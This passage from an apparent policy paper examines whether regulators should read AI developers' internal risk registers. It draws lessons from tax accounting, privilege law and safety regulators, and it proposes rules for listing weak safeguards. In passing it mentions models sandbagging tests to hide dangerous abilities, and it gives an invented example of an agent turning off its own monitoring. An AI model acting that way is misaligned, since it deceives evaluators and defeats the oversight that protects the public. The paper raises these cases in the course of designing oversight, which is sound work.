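A developer that cannot defeat a demand for its register might try to make the register privileged by having its lawyers run it. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). An engineer's message asking a lawyer whether a failed test triggers a reporting duty may be privileged, but the fact that the test failed is not.

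Work-product protection would also be hard to claim, because under *Textron* it depends on why a company writes a document. After the ruling, the law firm Perkins Coie told its clients that having lawyers prepare or review the papers would not by itself keep them from the IRS.

A 2020 court ruling involved something closer to an AI incident, a data breach at the bank Capital One. After a hacker stole information about roughly 100 million people in 2019, the bank's outside lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to report on what had gone wrong. Customers sued and asked for the report. A federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees and several regulators.

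A register that engineers use to schedule repairs would probably not be privileged, because the developer needs it to run its business whether or not anyone sues. Sending every entry through the legal department would slow repairs and still leave most of the register open to demands for disclosure. The developer would have a much stronger claim of privilege over a separate memo in which lawyers who expected a lawsuit over an incident assessed the firm's chances of losing.

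Under *United States v. Deloitte LLP* (2010), part of a document can be protected as work product. In a tax dispute with Dow Chemical, the government sought a draft memo by Dow's auditor, Deloitte, recording a meeting at which Dow's lawyers discussed possible litigation. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an auditor's memo could be work product if it recorded lawyers' thinking about an expected lawsuit, and it sent the memo back to the trial judge to decide which parts qualified. A court could similarly let an AI developer black out a lawyer's forecast of a lawsuit in a risk register entry and hand over the rest.

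Corporate finance officers wanted wider protection. In *FEI Committees File Brief With Supreme Court Urging Review in Textron Case*, Horowitz and Kenworthy (2010) argued on their behalf that accounting rules force companies to record candid legal opinions about all kinds of pending and threatened lawsuits. Like the *Textron* dissent, they warned that private opponents could then read those opinions. Some trial courts had refused to allow that, including in a 1993 case about Pfizer's reserves for product liability claims. The brief also pointed out that Textron had answered all of the IRS's more than 500 requests for information except those for its working papers.

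This argument applies better to a tax list than to a risk register. A tax reserve depends on who would win a dispute, so it is hard to separate from legal opinion, but an engineer who estimates how often a filter fails is not predicting a court's decision. An AI regulator also has fewer other records to work from than the IRS.

Legal privilege protects developers even less in Europe. The Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that privilege in the Commission's competition investigations does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. An earlier ruling limited it to independent lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. If the same rules apply under the AI Act, the Commission could read a memo by an American developer's legal department even if the memo would be privileged in California.

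### Keeping privilege after sharing a document

A developer that voluntarily shows a regulator a privileged document usually loses the privilege against everyone else. Companies have asked American courts to recognise "selective waiver", which would let them share a document with the government and still withhold it from private plaintiffs. Most federal appeals courts to consider the idea have rejected it, including the Ninth Circuit in 2012. A company that objects and hands over the document only when compelled has a better chance of keeping the privilege. A developer that fears private lawsuits therefore has a reason to fight a regulator's request even if it does not mind the regulator reading the document.

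In 2006, Congress provided that a bank that gives privileged information to its supervisors does not lose the privilege against anyone else (12 U.S.C. § 1828(x)). The rule covers federal, state and foreign banking authorities. An AI statute could copy it and include the EU's AI Office, since a privileged document that a developer gives to the Office could otherwise become evidence in an American lawsuit. Congress would be best placed to pass such a rule because federal courts apply federal law on work product, so a California statute could not fully bind them.

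Sharing documents with an independent auditor does not necessarily waive all legal protection for them. *Protecting Abusive Tax Avoidance* (Ventry, 2008) criticises the trial court's decision in favour of Textron, but notes its finding that Textron had given up attorney–client privilege, though not work-product protection, by showing its papers to its auditor. The First Circuit later reversed the outcome, but the D.C. Circuit in *Deloitte* likewise held that Dow had kept work-product protection for documents it shared with its auditor, because the auditor was not Dow's opponent and had a duty of confidentiality.

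An AI auditor might not get the same treatment. In Illinois, the auditor's report goes to the Attorney General, who can sue, so a plaintiff could argue that the developer had in effect shown its legal analysis to an opponent. The developer could answer that it redacts the report first and that the auditor must otherwise keep its papers confidential. A non-waiver clause covering both auditors and regulators would settle the question.

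Such a clause would protect only entries that were already privileged. Most entries in a risk register would never have been privileged, so a person injured by an AI system could demand them from the developer in a lawsuit, whether or not a regulator had a copy. A legislature could bar plaintiffs from using the regulator's copy, as Sarbanes–Oxley does for papers that audit inspectors collect. Shielding the developer's original as well would deprive injured people of what may be their best evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

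## Whether access makes firms record fewer risks

Firms have long warned that they will write less candidly if a regulator can read what they write. Noël accepted that warning in the BP Canada case and the US Supreme Court rejected it in *Arthur Young*, both without data. Researchers have since tested part of it on American companies. After the IRS began requiring a list of uncertain tax positions, companies reported smaller reserves but claimed no fewer tax benefits. This suggests that a law requiring AI developers to list their known risks might also lead them to report less, although it doesn't show that engineers would stop writing risks down.

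Applied to AI, the claim is that staff who expect a regulator to read the risk register will leave faults out, describe them vaguely or discuss them somewhere else. But a register can get shorter for good reasons as well as bad ones. Suppose a regulator gains access to the register with the invented entry on the biological weapons filter. The firm could respond in three ways:

- **Less risk-taking.** The firm repairs the filter or delays the model because it expects questions. The entry disappears because the fault has.
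- **Less recording.** Testers report the result by phone, or managers cancel the next round of tests. The fault remains, but nobody can look it up.
- **Relabelling.** The result stays on file, but the firm calls it a limitation of the test, or lowers the risk score until it no longer has to report the fault.

An observer would need to measure the risk itself, as well as count entries, to tell which of these had happened. Tax researchers could measure the risk because a tax return shows how much tax the company paid.

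### Smaller reserves, same tax benefits

A company that avoids recording a reserve for a tax position can usually avoid listing that position on Schedule UTP. Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting*, found signs that some companies did this. Their reserves fell after the disclosure requirement began, but they did not claim fewer benefits on their federal returns. They seem to have kept their doubtful positions but changed how they accounted for them. Reserves fell mainly at multinationals and at companies that had held large reserves.

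Earlier researchers had only public accounts, so they could not tell whether companies had given up doubtful tax positions or just stopped reserving for them. Towery's *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures of Tax Uncertainty*, a shorter version from 2014, describes how confidential tax returns helped. The schedule at first covered only companies with at least $100 million in assets, so Towery could compare how they and smaller companies changed between 2007 and 2011. This comparison should cancel out anything that affected both groups, such as the recession.

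*Tax Uncertainty and Corporation Compliance*, a set of conference slides by Rupert, Towery and Duxbury (2014), gives early figures from 5,121 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year). New reserves, on the study's scaled measure, fell by 0.0041 more at the companies that had to file the schedule (standard error 0.0017). Federal tax as a share of reported income fell by about 2.4 percentage points more at those companies (0.0237, standard error 0.0119). If the schedule had deterred companies from taking doubtful positions, their tax should have risen.

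Matt Smith of the US Treasury, who commented on the study at the conference, wondered whether companies had become more aggressive or whether smaller reserves had mechanically changed the income figure. Towery reported in her slides that the results held when she kept pre-tax income constant. Smith also suggested comparing companies just above and just below $100 million, since large and small companies differ in many other ways.

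Companies that the IRS continually audited cut their reserves even more than others did. Towery's explanation is that they faced the greatest risk that the IRS would follow up a listed position. This should worry AI regulators, because the developers they supervise most closely might have the strongest reason to relabel risks.

*Does Schedule UTP Have Uniform Long-Run Effects on Corporate Tax Planning?* (Honaker and Sharma, 2017) used a similar comparison for 2008 to 2013. It also found that companies reported lower uncertain benefits but that their cash tax rate did not change. Unlike Towery, it found no stronger response among companies with more foreign business, so it is unclear which companies relabelled most.

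### Were the old reserves too high?

A company might also have lowered its reserves because they were too high. According to research cited in *The Effect of Increased Private Tax Disclosure on the Relevance of Reserves* (Manlove, 2025), only 24 to 48 percent of the money companies set aside before Schedule UTP went to settlements with tax authorities. One reason was FIN 48, the American accounting rule that has required companies to publish their total tax reserves since 2007. The rule makes companies assume that the tax authority will find and examine every doubtful position.

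Manlove found that once companies had to file the schedule, the share of reserves ending in settlements rose by 21 to 28 percent of its average. He also checked whether companies had started to reserve too little and found no sign of it. Wu (2022) likewise concluded in *Do Private Tax Disclosures Affect the Quality of Public Financial Reporting?* that companies went from reserving too much to reserving about the right amount.

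This is a serious alternative to Towery's reading, but the settlement figures cannot rule out concealment. Suppose a company has reserves of $10 million and pays $3 million in settlements, or 30 percent. It then drops a $2 million reserve for a position the IRS never finds. It still pays $3 million, but that is now 37.5 percent of its reserves, so the reserves look more accurate even though the company has only hidden a position. The check for reserving too little would not detect this either, because a position the IRS never finds leads to no settlement.

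Neither reading suggests that companies wrote less. A company that wants to drop a reserve has to give its auditor evidence that the position is sound. Manlove cites research in which tax executives said they did more analysis and documentation because they expected the IRS to examine every listed position. So the list could shrink while the supporting files grew. An AI developer might similarly write a long memo explaining why a failed test did not count. A regulator that saw only the list would not learn of the memo, but it might find it if it could inspect the developer's records.

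### Caution, publicity and exit

There is little evidence that the private schedule made companies more cautious. Henry, Massel and Towery (2016), in *Increased Tax Disclosures and Corporate Tax Avoidance*, studied long-term changes in tax avoidance after three disclosure rules. They found more avoidance after two confidential schedules, Schedule UTP and an earlier one that reconciles a company's accounts with its tax return, and less after FIN 48, whose disclosures are public. This may mean that publicity deters companies more than a private filing does. But these are only associations, and other changes in tax planning over the same years could explain them.

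The schedule did help the IRS somewhat. *The Effectiveness of Schedule UTP* (Howard and Massel, 2019) found that companies were 3.4 percent less likely to release a reserve because the IRS had run out of time to challenge the position after the schedule began. The improvement came from domestic companies. There was no evidence of one among multinationals, whose reserves fell most in Towery's data. *The Uncertain Tax Position Statement Does Not Contain Sufficient Information* (2018), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, called for the schedule to include more useful information.

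The IRS added the extra requirements in 2022. Barber, Hollie and Massel (2024) warn in *The concerns of linking IRS tax disclosures to financial statements* that these requirements may give companies more reason to alter their reserves. A regulator that responds to thin entries by asking for more detail could therefore end up with fewer entries.

Not filing the schedule was also a poor sign of caution. According to Rupert and colleagues' slides, the taxable income of public companies that filed in 2010 was 27.8 percent below the income in their accounts, compared with 37.2 percent for those that did not file. Many legitimate deductions create such gaps, and the non-filers included companies with nothing to report. Even so, an AI regulator should not assume that the developer with the shortest list of risks has the safest models.

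*IRS Attention* (Bozanic, Hoopes and colleagues, 2017) counted how often the IRS downloaded companies' annual reports from 2004 to 2014. Downloads rose after FIN 48 and fell after Schedule UTP, which gave the IRS tax information directly. Companies also wrote more about tax in their public reports after Schedule UTP, perhaps because the IRS already had the information and publishing it would do them less harm. A confidential AI filing could likewise lead developers to write more in their public safety reports. But longer disclosures aren't necessarily more candid, and a download doesn't show what the IRS did with the report.

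Some companies may have avoided disclosure by leaving the stock market. Yost (2020), in *Do Tax-Based Proprietary Costs Discourage Public Listing?*, studied the months between the announcement of FIN 48 and the first disclosures under it. A company one standard deviation more tax-aggressive was 27.3 to 50.4 percent more likely, in relative terms, to announce that it was going private. The effect appeared only among companies that were mostly domestic and those not already under yearly tax audit, which had the most to lose from a new public signal. An AI developer might avoid disclosure by keeping its most capable model for internal use, where the EU's powers are less certain.

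These studies all concern disclosures that depend on reserves. They are good evidence that companies will relabel doubts to avoid a reporting threshold, at least when their own judgement determines whether they cross it. They are much weaker evidence about general inspection, where a firm cannot avoid disclosure by lowering a rating but may worry about anything it writes down. AI developers could also relabel more easily than taxpayers, since no auditor has to approve a lower risk score.

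### What safety regulators chose

Nuclear plants show that firms can keep recording faults when a regulator reads the records. For decades, Appendix B to Part 50 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations has required plants to identify and correct faults promptly. For serious faults, the plant must also find the cause and prevent a repeat. NRC inspectors based at the plant routinely read these corrective-action records, and one plant can produce thousands of entries a year.

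The NRC's enforcement policy gives nuclear plants a reason to keep recording problems. If a plant enters a minor violation in its corrective-action system and restores compliance, the NRC normally documents the violation without issuing a formal notice. A plant that leaves the violation out risks harsher treatment for the same fault. Resident inspectors can also check an entry against the equipment it describes, such as a faulty pump, but AI regulators cannot yet check entries this way.

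People can read every entry in a register without understanding what the entries mean. Staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio recorded acid deposits on the reactor for years, but neither the company nor the NRC recognised what the deposits meant. In 2002, workers discovered that the acid had eaten a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

Under section 820.180 of the US Food and Drug Administration's old quality regulation, inspectors could not routinely demand a medical-device maker's internal audit reports, audits of its suppliers or management reviews. They could ask a senior manager to certify in writing that the firm had done the audits and taken any necessary corrective action. They could also read complaint files and repair records, so most of the evidence of faulty products was still open to them.

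The FDA's new quality rule for medical devices, which took effect on 2 February 2026, adopts the international standard ISO 13485 and removes the exemption that kept firms' internal audit reports from FDA inspectors. It is too early to know whether the reports have become less candid. Researchers can test this unusually well, because the same firms wrote the same kind of report before and after the FDA gained access. If auditors reported fewer problems after the change while complaints about the devices stayed level, the warnings that access reduces candour would be much more credible.

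The US aviation system protects people who report safety problems. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can describe a mistake or near miss to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter. Under section 91.25 of its regulations, the FAA may not use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. It can still act if it learns of a violation another way, but it normally waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it to NASA within ten days.

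This kind of protection works well when the person reporting fears losing a licence. An engineer who records a weak filter usually has less at stake personally, but the developer could face a delayed release and a large fine. The NRC's lenient treatment of minor faults that nuclear plants record and repair is a closer model for developers. An aviation-style channel would suit near misses caused by staff, such as when an employee turns off a monitoring system by mistake.

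### Signs from AI developers

No published study compares AI developers' registers before and after a regulator gained access, and the EU's power is only months old. The best available evidence comes from other parts of the same companies.

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company had changed how it handled research on sensitive subjects after Frances Haugen leaked internal studies in 2021. They said Meta suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that legal privilege might cover the work, and describe their findings more vaguely. Meta denied suppressing research and pointed to nearly 180 studies it had approved since 2022. If the employees are right, Meta did much of what the candour argument predicts, but it was responding to a press leak rather than to a regulator's routine access.

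In 2023, Judge James Donato found in a competition lawsuit brought by Epic Games that Google had let employees decide whether to save chats that would otherwise be deleted after 24 hours, even though the company had a legal duty to preserve evidence. An engineer could have discussed a failed safety test in such a chat without the result ever reaching a register. The case did not concern AI safety, so it is not evidence that Google's safety staff did this.

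Staff may also fear their employer more than they fear a regulator. In May 2024 OpenAI abandoned exit agreements under which former employees who criticised it could lose shares they had already earned. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly asked AI companies to provide anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. A regulator's access could make employees like them more willing to record risks, because managers would find it harder to hide an entry.

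Redactions in published risk reports are weaker evidence. A redacted passage shows that someone wrote the material down and the developer kept it, which suggests that firms can be more candid in unpublished text than in public. But Anthropic chose to let METR review its redacted material, and redactions can't show what staff decided not to write.

The fear of lawsuits could be overstated. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that good documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability by showing that it took care. They cite research in the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers took a similar view. They also cite a 1932 American case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio fell short of the required care, even though few tugs carried one. By the same logic, a developer could not excuse having no register by showing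 that its rivals had none either.

The argument is convincing for faults that the developer repairs quickly. But an entry showing that the developer knew about a dangerous fault for a year and did nothing would help anyone suing it. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to leave out the entries a regulator most needs. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts let serious problems persist despite formal compliance. A developer could similarly fill in every field of its register without addressing the question that worried its staff.

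### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Less recording | Relabelling | Less risk-taking | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep a register | Prevents it best when tied to events such as failed tests | Does little | Does little alone | Paperwork and trivial entries |
| Penalties for omission | Deter it if someone can find the gaps | Deter it if the law also covers misleading labels | Do little alone | Defensive over-reporting |
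| Limits on enforcement use | Remove one reason for silence | Remove one reason to soften an entry | May weaken the pressure to repair | Some violations go unpunished |
| Whistleblower protection | Makes gaps easier to find | Helps expose false labels | Helps indirectly | Disputes and possible leaks |

A duty to keep a register should start with events that the firm cannot easily redefine. For instance, the law could make a developer number each planned safety test before running it and enter the result under that number. An inspector could then see that a result was missing and ask for it. Managers could still avoid bad results by planning fewer tests, so the law would also need to set a minimum. The duty would do little to stop a developer from entering 9 failures out of 60 and calling them unimportant, but requiring the raw result would at least let a regulator reach its own view.

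Penalties for omission work only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. Suppose a developer expects an honest entry to cost it €2 million in delays, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that anyone will discover an omission. The penalty would have to exceed:

€2 million ÷ 0.05 = €40 million

California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small. The EU's maximum, 3 percent of turnover, would be €300 million for a company with turnover of €10 billion, though the Commission might not impose the full amount. Better detection could do more than a larger fine. If the chance of discovery rose to 50 percent, a €4 million penalty would be enough. Heavy penalties also encourage firms to record everything, and a small regulator could miss an important entry among thousands of trivial ones.

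Limiting how regulators can use register entries in enforcement addresses a developer's motive for hiding faults. A statute could bar fines based on an entry that the developer made promptly and acted on by a set deadline. The protection should end if the developer misses the deadline, misleads the regulator or causes serious harm, much as the FAA's protection excludes accidents and crimes. Otherwise a developer could record a dangerous fault, leave it unrepaired and claim immunity. The regulator would also need to remain free to order a repair or stop a release, or it could know about a danger and be unable to act. The EU currently offers no such protection. Even strong limits on enforcement would not reassure a developer that mainly fears private lawsuits.

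Whistleblower protection makes it riskier for a firm to leave a risk out of its register, because anyone who knows about the omission might report it. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a missing entry might have less protection. Managers could also respond to whistleblower protection by telling fewer people about faults, which would make the faults harder to fix. Reports should go to an official with secure systems, since a public complaint could help attackers.

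None of these remedies makes a developer take fewer risks unless some other rule requires it to fix the problems it records. A regulator could find out whether its access was improving safeguards or only reducing what developers recorded by paying outside testers to attack the same safeguards every year. If a developer recorded fewer failures and the testers also got through less often, the safeguards had probably improved. If it recorded fewer failures but the testers got through as often as before, the regulator could check whether the developer was still recording the missing failures under another name.

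## Whether accounting standards can define a known AI risk

To penalise a developer for leaving a known risk out of its register, a law has to define a known risk. Accountants already have a working definition of a known tax risk. Each year, companies decide which of their tax positions are doubtful enough to affect the accounts, and auditors check the result. Several of the accounting rules would suit AI, especially the rule that a company can't assume a problem will go unnoticed. But the usual probability tests for recording a loss would leave out unlikely catastrophes, which matter most to AI regulators.

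### How the US standard measures doubt

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting standards, issued FIN 48 in June 2006 so that companies would account for doubtful tax positions consistently. The rules are now in ASC 740-10, a section of the board's codified standards. In its guidance *FASB Interpretation No. 48, "Accounting for Uncertainty in Income Taxes"*, the IRS classes the documents that support a company's FIN 48 judgements as tax accrual working papers.

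Deloitte's *Uncertainty in Income Taxes* explains the standard's two steps. In the first, the company decides whether its position is more likely than not (a chance of more than 50 percent) to survive an examination, including any appeals and litigation. The company must assume that the tax authority will examine the position and will know everything relevant. If the position fails this test, the company cannot count any of the tax benefit in its accounts.

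If the position passes, the company works out how much of the benefit to count. It takes the largest amount that it has a more than 50 percent chance of keeping in a settlement with the authority. Suppose a company claims a benefit of 100 and expects one of three outcomes:

| Amount kept | Chance of this outcome | Chance of keeping at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 75 | 25% | 55% |
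| 40 | 45% | 100% |

The company has a 30 percent chance of keeping the full 100 and a 55 percent chance of keeping at least 75, so it recognises 75 and reserves 25. It could still expect to win in court, because companies often give up part of a good claim to avoid a lawsuit.

The method gives an odd result when no compromise is possible. A company with a 55 percent chance of keeping the full 100 and a 45 percent chance of losing all of it would recognise the full 100 and reserve nothing. Deloitte expects such cases to be rare and suggests that companies consider disclosing more about them. An AI rule based on this method could let a developer record nothing about a safeguard that had a 45 percent chance of failing completely.

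The international rules, set out in the IFRS Foundation's *IFRIC 23 Uncertainty over Income Tax Treatments* and in force since 2019, also require a company to assume that the tax authority has all the relevant information, but they calculate the reserve differently. The company reserves only for treatments that the authority probably won't accept. It bases the amount on either the single most likely outcome or the weighted average of all the outcomes, whichever it expects to be the better predictor.

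With the odds in the table, the most likely outcome is 40, which gives a reserve of 60. The weighted average is:

(30% × 100) + (25% × 75) + (45% × 40) = 66.75

That gives a reserve of 33.25. Textron's spreadsheet also weighted amounts by probability. The same estimates can lead to a reserve of 25, 33.25 or 60 depending on the method, so an AI law would have to specify the method as well as the threshold.

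### Lawsuits, warranties and unlikely disasters

Companies use other rules for doubtful losses outside income tax, such as those from lawsuits and product defects. The American rules, now in ASC 450, date from a 1975 standard that the PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975) reproduces. Under these rules, a future loss can be "probable", "reasonably possible" or "remote". A company records a loss if it is probable and the amount can be reasonably estimated. It describes a loss that is only reasonably possible in the notes to its accounts. In one of the standard's examples, a company will probably owe $2 million in a tax dispute and might owe another $8 million. It records the $2 million and discloses the rest.

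Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* notes that the American definitions of terms such as "probable" include no numbers. The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, the international counterpart, defines "probable" as more likely than not. If a loss is less likely than that, a company discloses it unless the possibility is remote. The international standard-setters were still debating amendments to IAS 37 in November 2026, according to the IFRS Foundation (2026), but the proposals do not change the meaning of "probable".

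These tests work badly for harms that are severe but unlikely. Compare two possible losses:

- a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000, with an expected cost of 10
- a 60 percent chance of losing 10, with an expected cost of 6

Under IAS 37, the company would record the second loss but not the first, even though the first has the higher expected cost. It would probably classify the first loss as remote, and so would not have to disclose that loss either. The result would be the same if the first loss were 10 million, because the size of a loss does not make it more probable.

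Accountants do record unlikely losses in some circumstances. Under the American rules on credit losses, a lender records the losses it expects on its loans before they become probable. IAS 37 treats similar obligations, such as product warranties, as a group. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 machines, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a costly failure. The chance of at least one failure is:

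1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A manufacturer would record a loss for a group of machines even though no single machine is likely to fail. Its estimate would be credible because it could draw on past repair records for many similar machines, but nobody has comparable records for catastrophes caused by frontier AI.

IAS 37 also requires an obligation to come from a past event. A company that has already contaminated land may have to record the cost of cleaning it up, but a factory owner who plans to install smoke filters does not yet record their cost. By the same logic, a developer about to release a model with a weak safeguard might have nothing to record until the model hurt someone. An AI rule should instead apply as soon as the developer finds the weakness.

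### Assuming a fully informed examiner

The most useful part of the tax standard for AI is its assumption that the examiner is fully informed. Under this assumption, a company cannot reduce its reserve on the grounds that the authority might miss something. Deloitte applies the same principle to a company that should have collected sales tax in one jurisdiction for 15 years but never did. The company must record everything it legally owes, even though the tax authority there has never contacted it and it thinks it is unlikely to get caught. A company also cannot conclude that a tax position is sound just because an auditor did not challenge it, since the auditor may have overlooked it.

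The American rule on lawsuits is weaker than the tax rule. If a company may have infringed a patent but the owner seems unaware of it, the company does not have to disclose this unless it thinks the owner will probably make a claim. Under a similar rule, a developer could omit a flaw in its biological weapons filter from the register because no outsider had found it. Under a rule like the tax one, it would have to assume that the regulator had seen every test result.

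An assumption of full knowledge cannot include facts that nobody knows. A tax examiner can learn the facts of a transaction from the company's records, and a court can settle what the law means. But Ziosi and colleagues find that AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes quickly. A model might also hide a dangerous ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A law should therefore define full knowledge as everything the developer and its testers have found, and require the developer to assume that an attacker understands how its safeguards work.

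This would probably produce a longer list, including some faults that nobody ever exploits. In tax, the same assumption is one reason companies' reserves were much larger than their eventual settlements. An overlong list takes a regulator longer to review, but a missing entry could leave a dangerous fault unrepaired.

### Deciding what counts as one risk

In accounting, the unit of account is whatever a company treats as a single item. For tax, a company chooses the unit based on how it prepares its return and how it expects the tax authority to examine that return. Under the US standard, it should keep the same unit from year to year unless the facts change. Under IFRIC 23, it can assess several uncertain tax treatments together if that better predicts how the authority will resolve them.

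AI developers would have more freedom to choose. The invented filter test could produce one entry for the filter, nine for the requests that got through, or part of one entry for biological risk as a whole. A developer could take advantage of this if the law set a probability threshold. Suppose the law covered any route past the safeguards with at least a 20 percent chance of working, and a developer identified four independent routes with a 15 percent chance each. It would report none of them, although the chance that at least one would work is:

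1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48%

Combining items can also hide a problem, because a developer could report that its safeguards performed well on average when one of them had failed. The US tax standard bars companies from offsetting one position against another, and an AI law should likewise bar developers from offsetting one safeguard against another. The developer would have to list a weak filter, but because safeguards back each other up, it could explain in its assessment of residual risk why good monitoring made the filter less dangerous.

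Laws that set thresholds for computing power raise a similar problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes that two models may differ only by a small amount of extra training, and suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models instead of each model separately. For a risk register, a reasonable unit would be one safeguard against one kind of harm in one family of models. The accounting concept transfers to AI, but the regulator should choose the unit because developers do not yet have an established way to divide up their risks.

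### Opening and closing balances

US public companies must publish a table that reconciles their uncertain tax benefits at the start and end of the year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *When Should You Disclose an Uncertain Tax Position?* IAS 37 requires a similar reconciliation for other reserves, showing how much the company added, how much it used and how much it reversed as no longer needed.

A developer could reconcile the number of open weaknesses in the same way. The figures below are invented.

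| | Severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|
| Open at the start of the year | 4 | 12 |
| Found during the year | +3 | +7 |
| Repaired and retested | −2 | −9 |
| Moved from severe to less severe | −1 | +1 |
| Open at the end of the year | 4 | 11 |

The fourth row would be especially useful because it would reveal relabelling, which tax researchers have found signs of among companies. The regulator could ask why the developer had moved a weakness to the lower category, and another accounting rule would limit the acceptable answers. ASC 740-10 lets a company change its judgement about an earlier tax position only because of new information, not because it has reinterpreted what it already knew. Under the same rule, a developer could not move a weak filter to the lower category without a new test, a repair or some other new evidence.

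The reconciliation should include models that the developer has not released. In a comparable tax example from PwC, a company plans to claim a refund after year-end, and the claim includes a doubtful benefit of $10,000. That amount still belongs in the year-end table.

Reconciliation transfers well to AI risks as long as the developer counts weaknesses instead of money. The counts would not measure danger, since one severe weakness could matter more than ten others. A reconciliation also would not reveal a weakness that the developer had never entered in the register.

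### Materiality

According to The Tax Adviser, companies apply the two-step tax test only to material positions. An item is material if it could affect the decisions of investors and others who rely on the accounts, which usually depends partly on the company's size. Suppose companies ignored anything below 5 percent of yearly profit. A company with a $20 million profit would have to consider any loss above $1 million, while a company with a $20 billion profit could ignore a loss of $900 million.

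An accounting threshold would be most lenient for the richest AI developers, though their models may be the most dangerous. Safety engineers use a more suitable measure, the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this definition, from ISO/IEC Guide 51, with the one in ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. An AI law should use the safety definition and set the same threshold for every developer. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk offers one possible threshold.

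Developers' own policies would not provide a usable threshold. All twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Several developers also judged risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could fall together.

### Measuring risk without money

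Deloitte stresses that a company's total tax reserve is an accounting entry and does not set aside any cash. But it gives investors a single figure, and the company will eventually learn how much tax it owes.

A developer could try to produce a similar figure by assigning a monetary value to deaths and multiplying it by their probability. The value would be controversial, and the probability would often be little better than a guess. If a filter blocks all 60 harmful requests that testers send it, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. Even then, they would not know how likely anyone was to attempt an attack, or to succeed with the model's help.

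Accounting's practice of measuring losses in money therefore does not carry over to AI risks, but its rule for losses that a company cannot estimate is useful. Under the 1975 standard, if such a loss is at least reasonably possible, the company describes it and states that it cannot give an estimate. IAS 37 treats cases with no reliable estimate as extremely rare, but they would be common in AI. A developer should have to list a serious weakness even if it cannot quantify the danger.

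Current work on AI risk thresholds offers an alternative to measuring risk in money. Stelling and colleagues assessed developers against a framework that uses key risk indicators and key control indicators. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model might be, such as its score on a test of biological knowledge. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works. If the model crosses the risk threshold, the safeguard has to reach a matching level, and if it cannot, the developer should pause development or deployment.

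The hypothetical filter blocked 51 of 60 harmful requests, or 85 percent. If the law required 95 percent for a model this capable, the filter would fall short by ten percentage points. With only 60 requests, the true failure rate could be from about 8 to 26 percent, but even 8 percent is above the 5 percent the law would allow. The regulator could classify the shortfall as a known risk without estimating the chance of an attack.

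Choosing the required level would still take judgement. Someone would have to show that blocking 95 percent of requests with a filter keeps the danger low enough, and developers have published little that would help. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a developer would score if it adopted the best practice of all twelve companies in every category. That developer would score only 28 percent for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas they examined. They suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. A regulator would have to set its first thresholds on little evidence and include a margin for error.

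### A rule for what goes on the list

An AI law could test whether a safeguard works instead of whether a catastrophe is likely. The US tax standard is similar in that a company cannot count a benefit until it has good reason to think its claim would be upheld. A developer would have to list a safeguard as weak unless it had good evidence that the safeguard met the required level. A more-likely-than-not standard would be too low for severe harms, so the required strength of evidence should increase with the possible harm.

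Two events could each put a weakness on the list:

- **Failed test:** a safeguard does not reach the required level, or the developer has no valid test that could show whether it does.
- **Severity:** an employee or outside tester has described a credible way for the weakness to contribute to a catastrophe, even if it is unlikely.

The table compares this rule with the more-likely-than-not test for recording a loss. All the findings are invented.

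| Finding | Accounting test for a loss | Proposed AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| A biological weapons filter blocks 85% of test requests, and the law requires 95%. | Not recorded, because an attack is unlikely | Listed after a failed test |
| An engineer explains how an agent could turn off its own monitoring. Nobody has tested the idea. | Not recorded, because the harm is unlikely | Listed for severity |
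| A model is too capable for the existing tests to show whether its safeguards are adequate. | Not recorded, because nobody can estimate the loss | Listed for lack of a valid test |
| A chatbot often gives the wrong train times, and customers will probably claim refunds. | Recorded if the total is material | Not listed |

The main objection is that developers could game both triggers. They could practise the official test in private and run it only once they expected to pass. Managers could tell engineers not to write down possible attacks, or dismiss an attack as not credible. Casper and colleagues expect similar "creative compliance" with rules on computing power, where a company follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. Their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. The figure left out the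 cost of R1, another model that DeepSeek had used to train V3.

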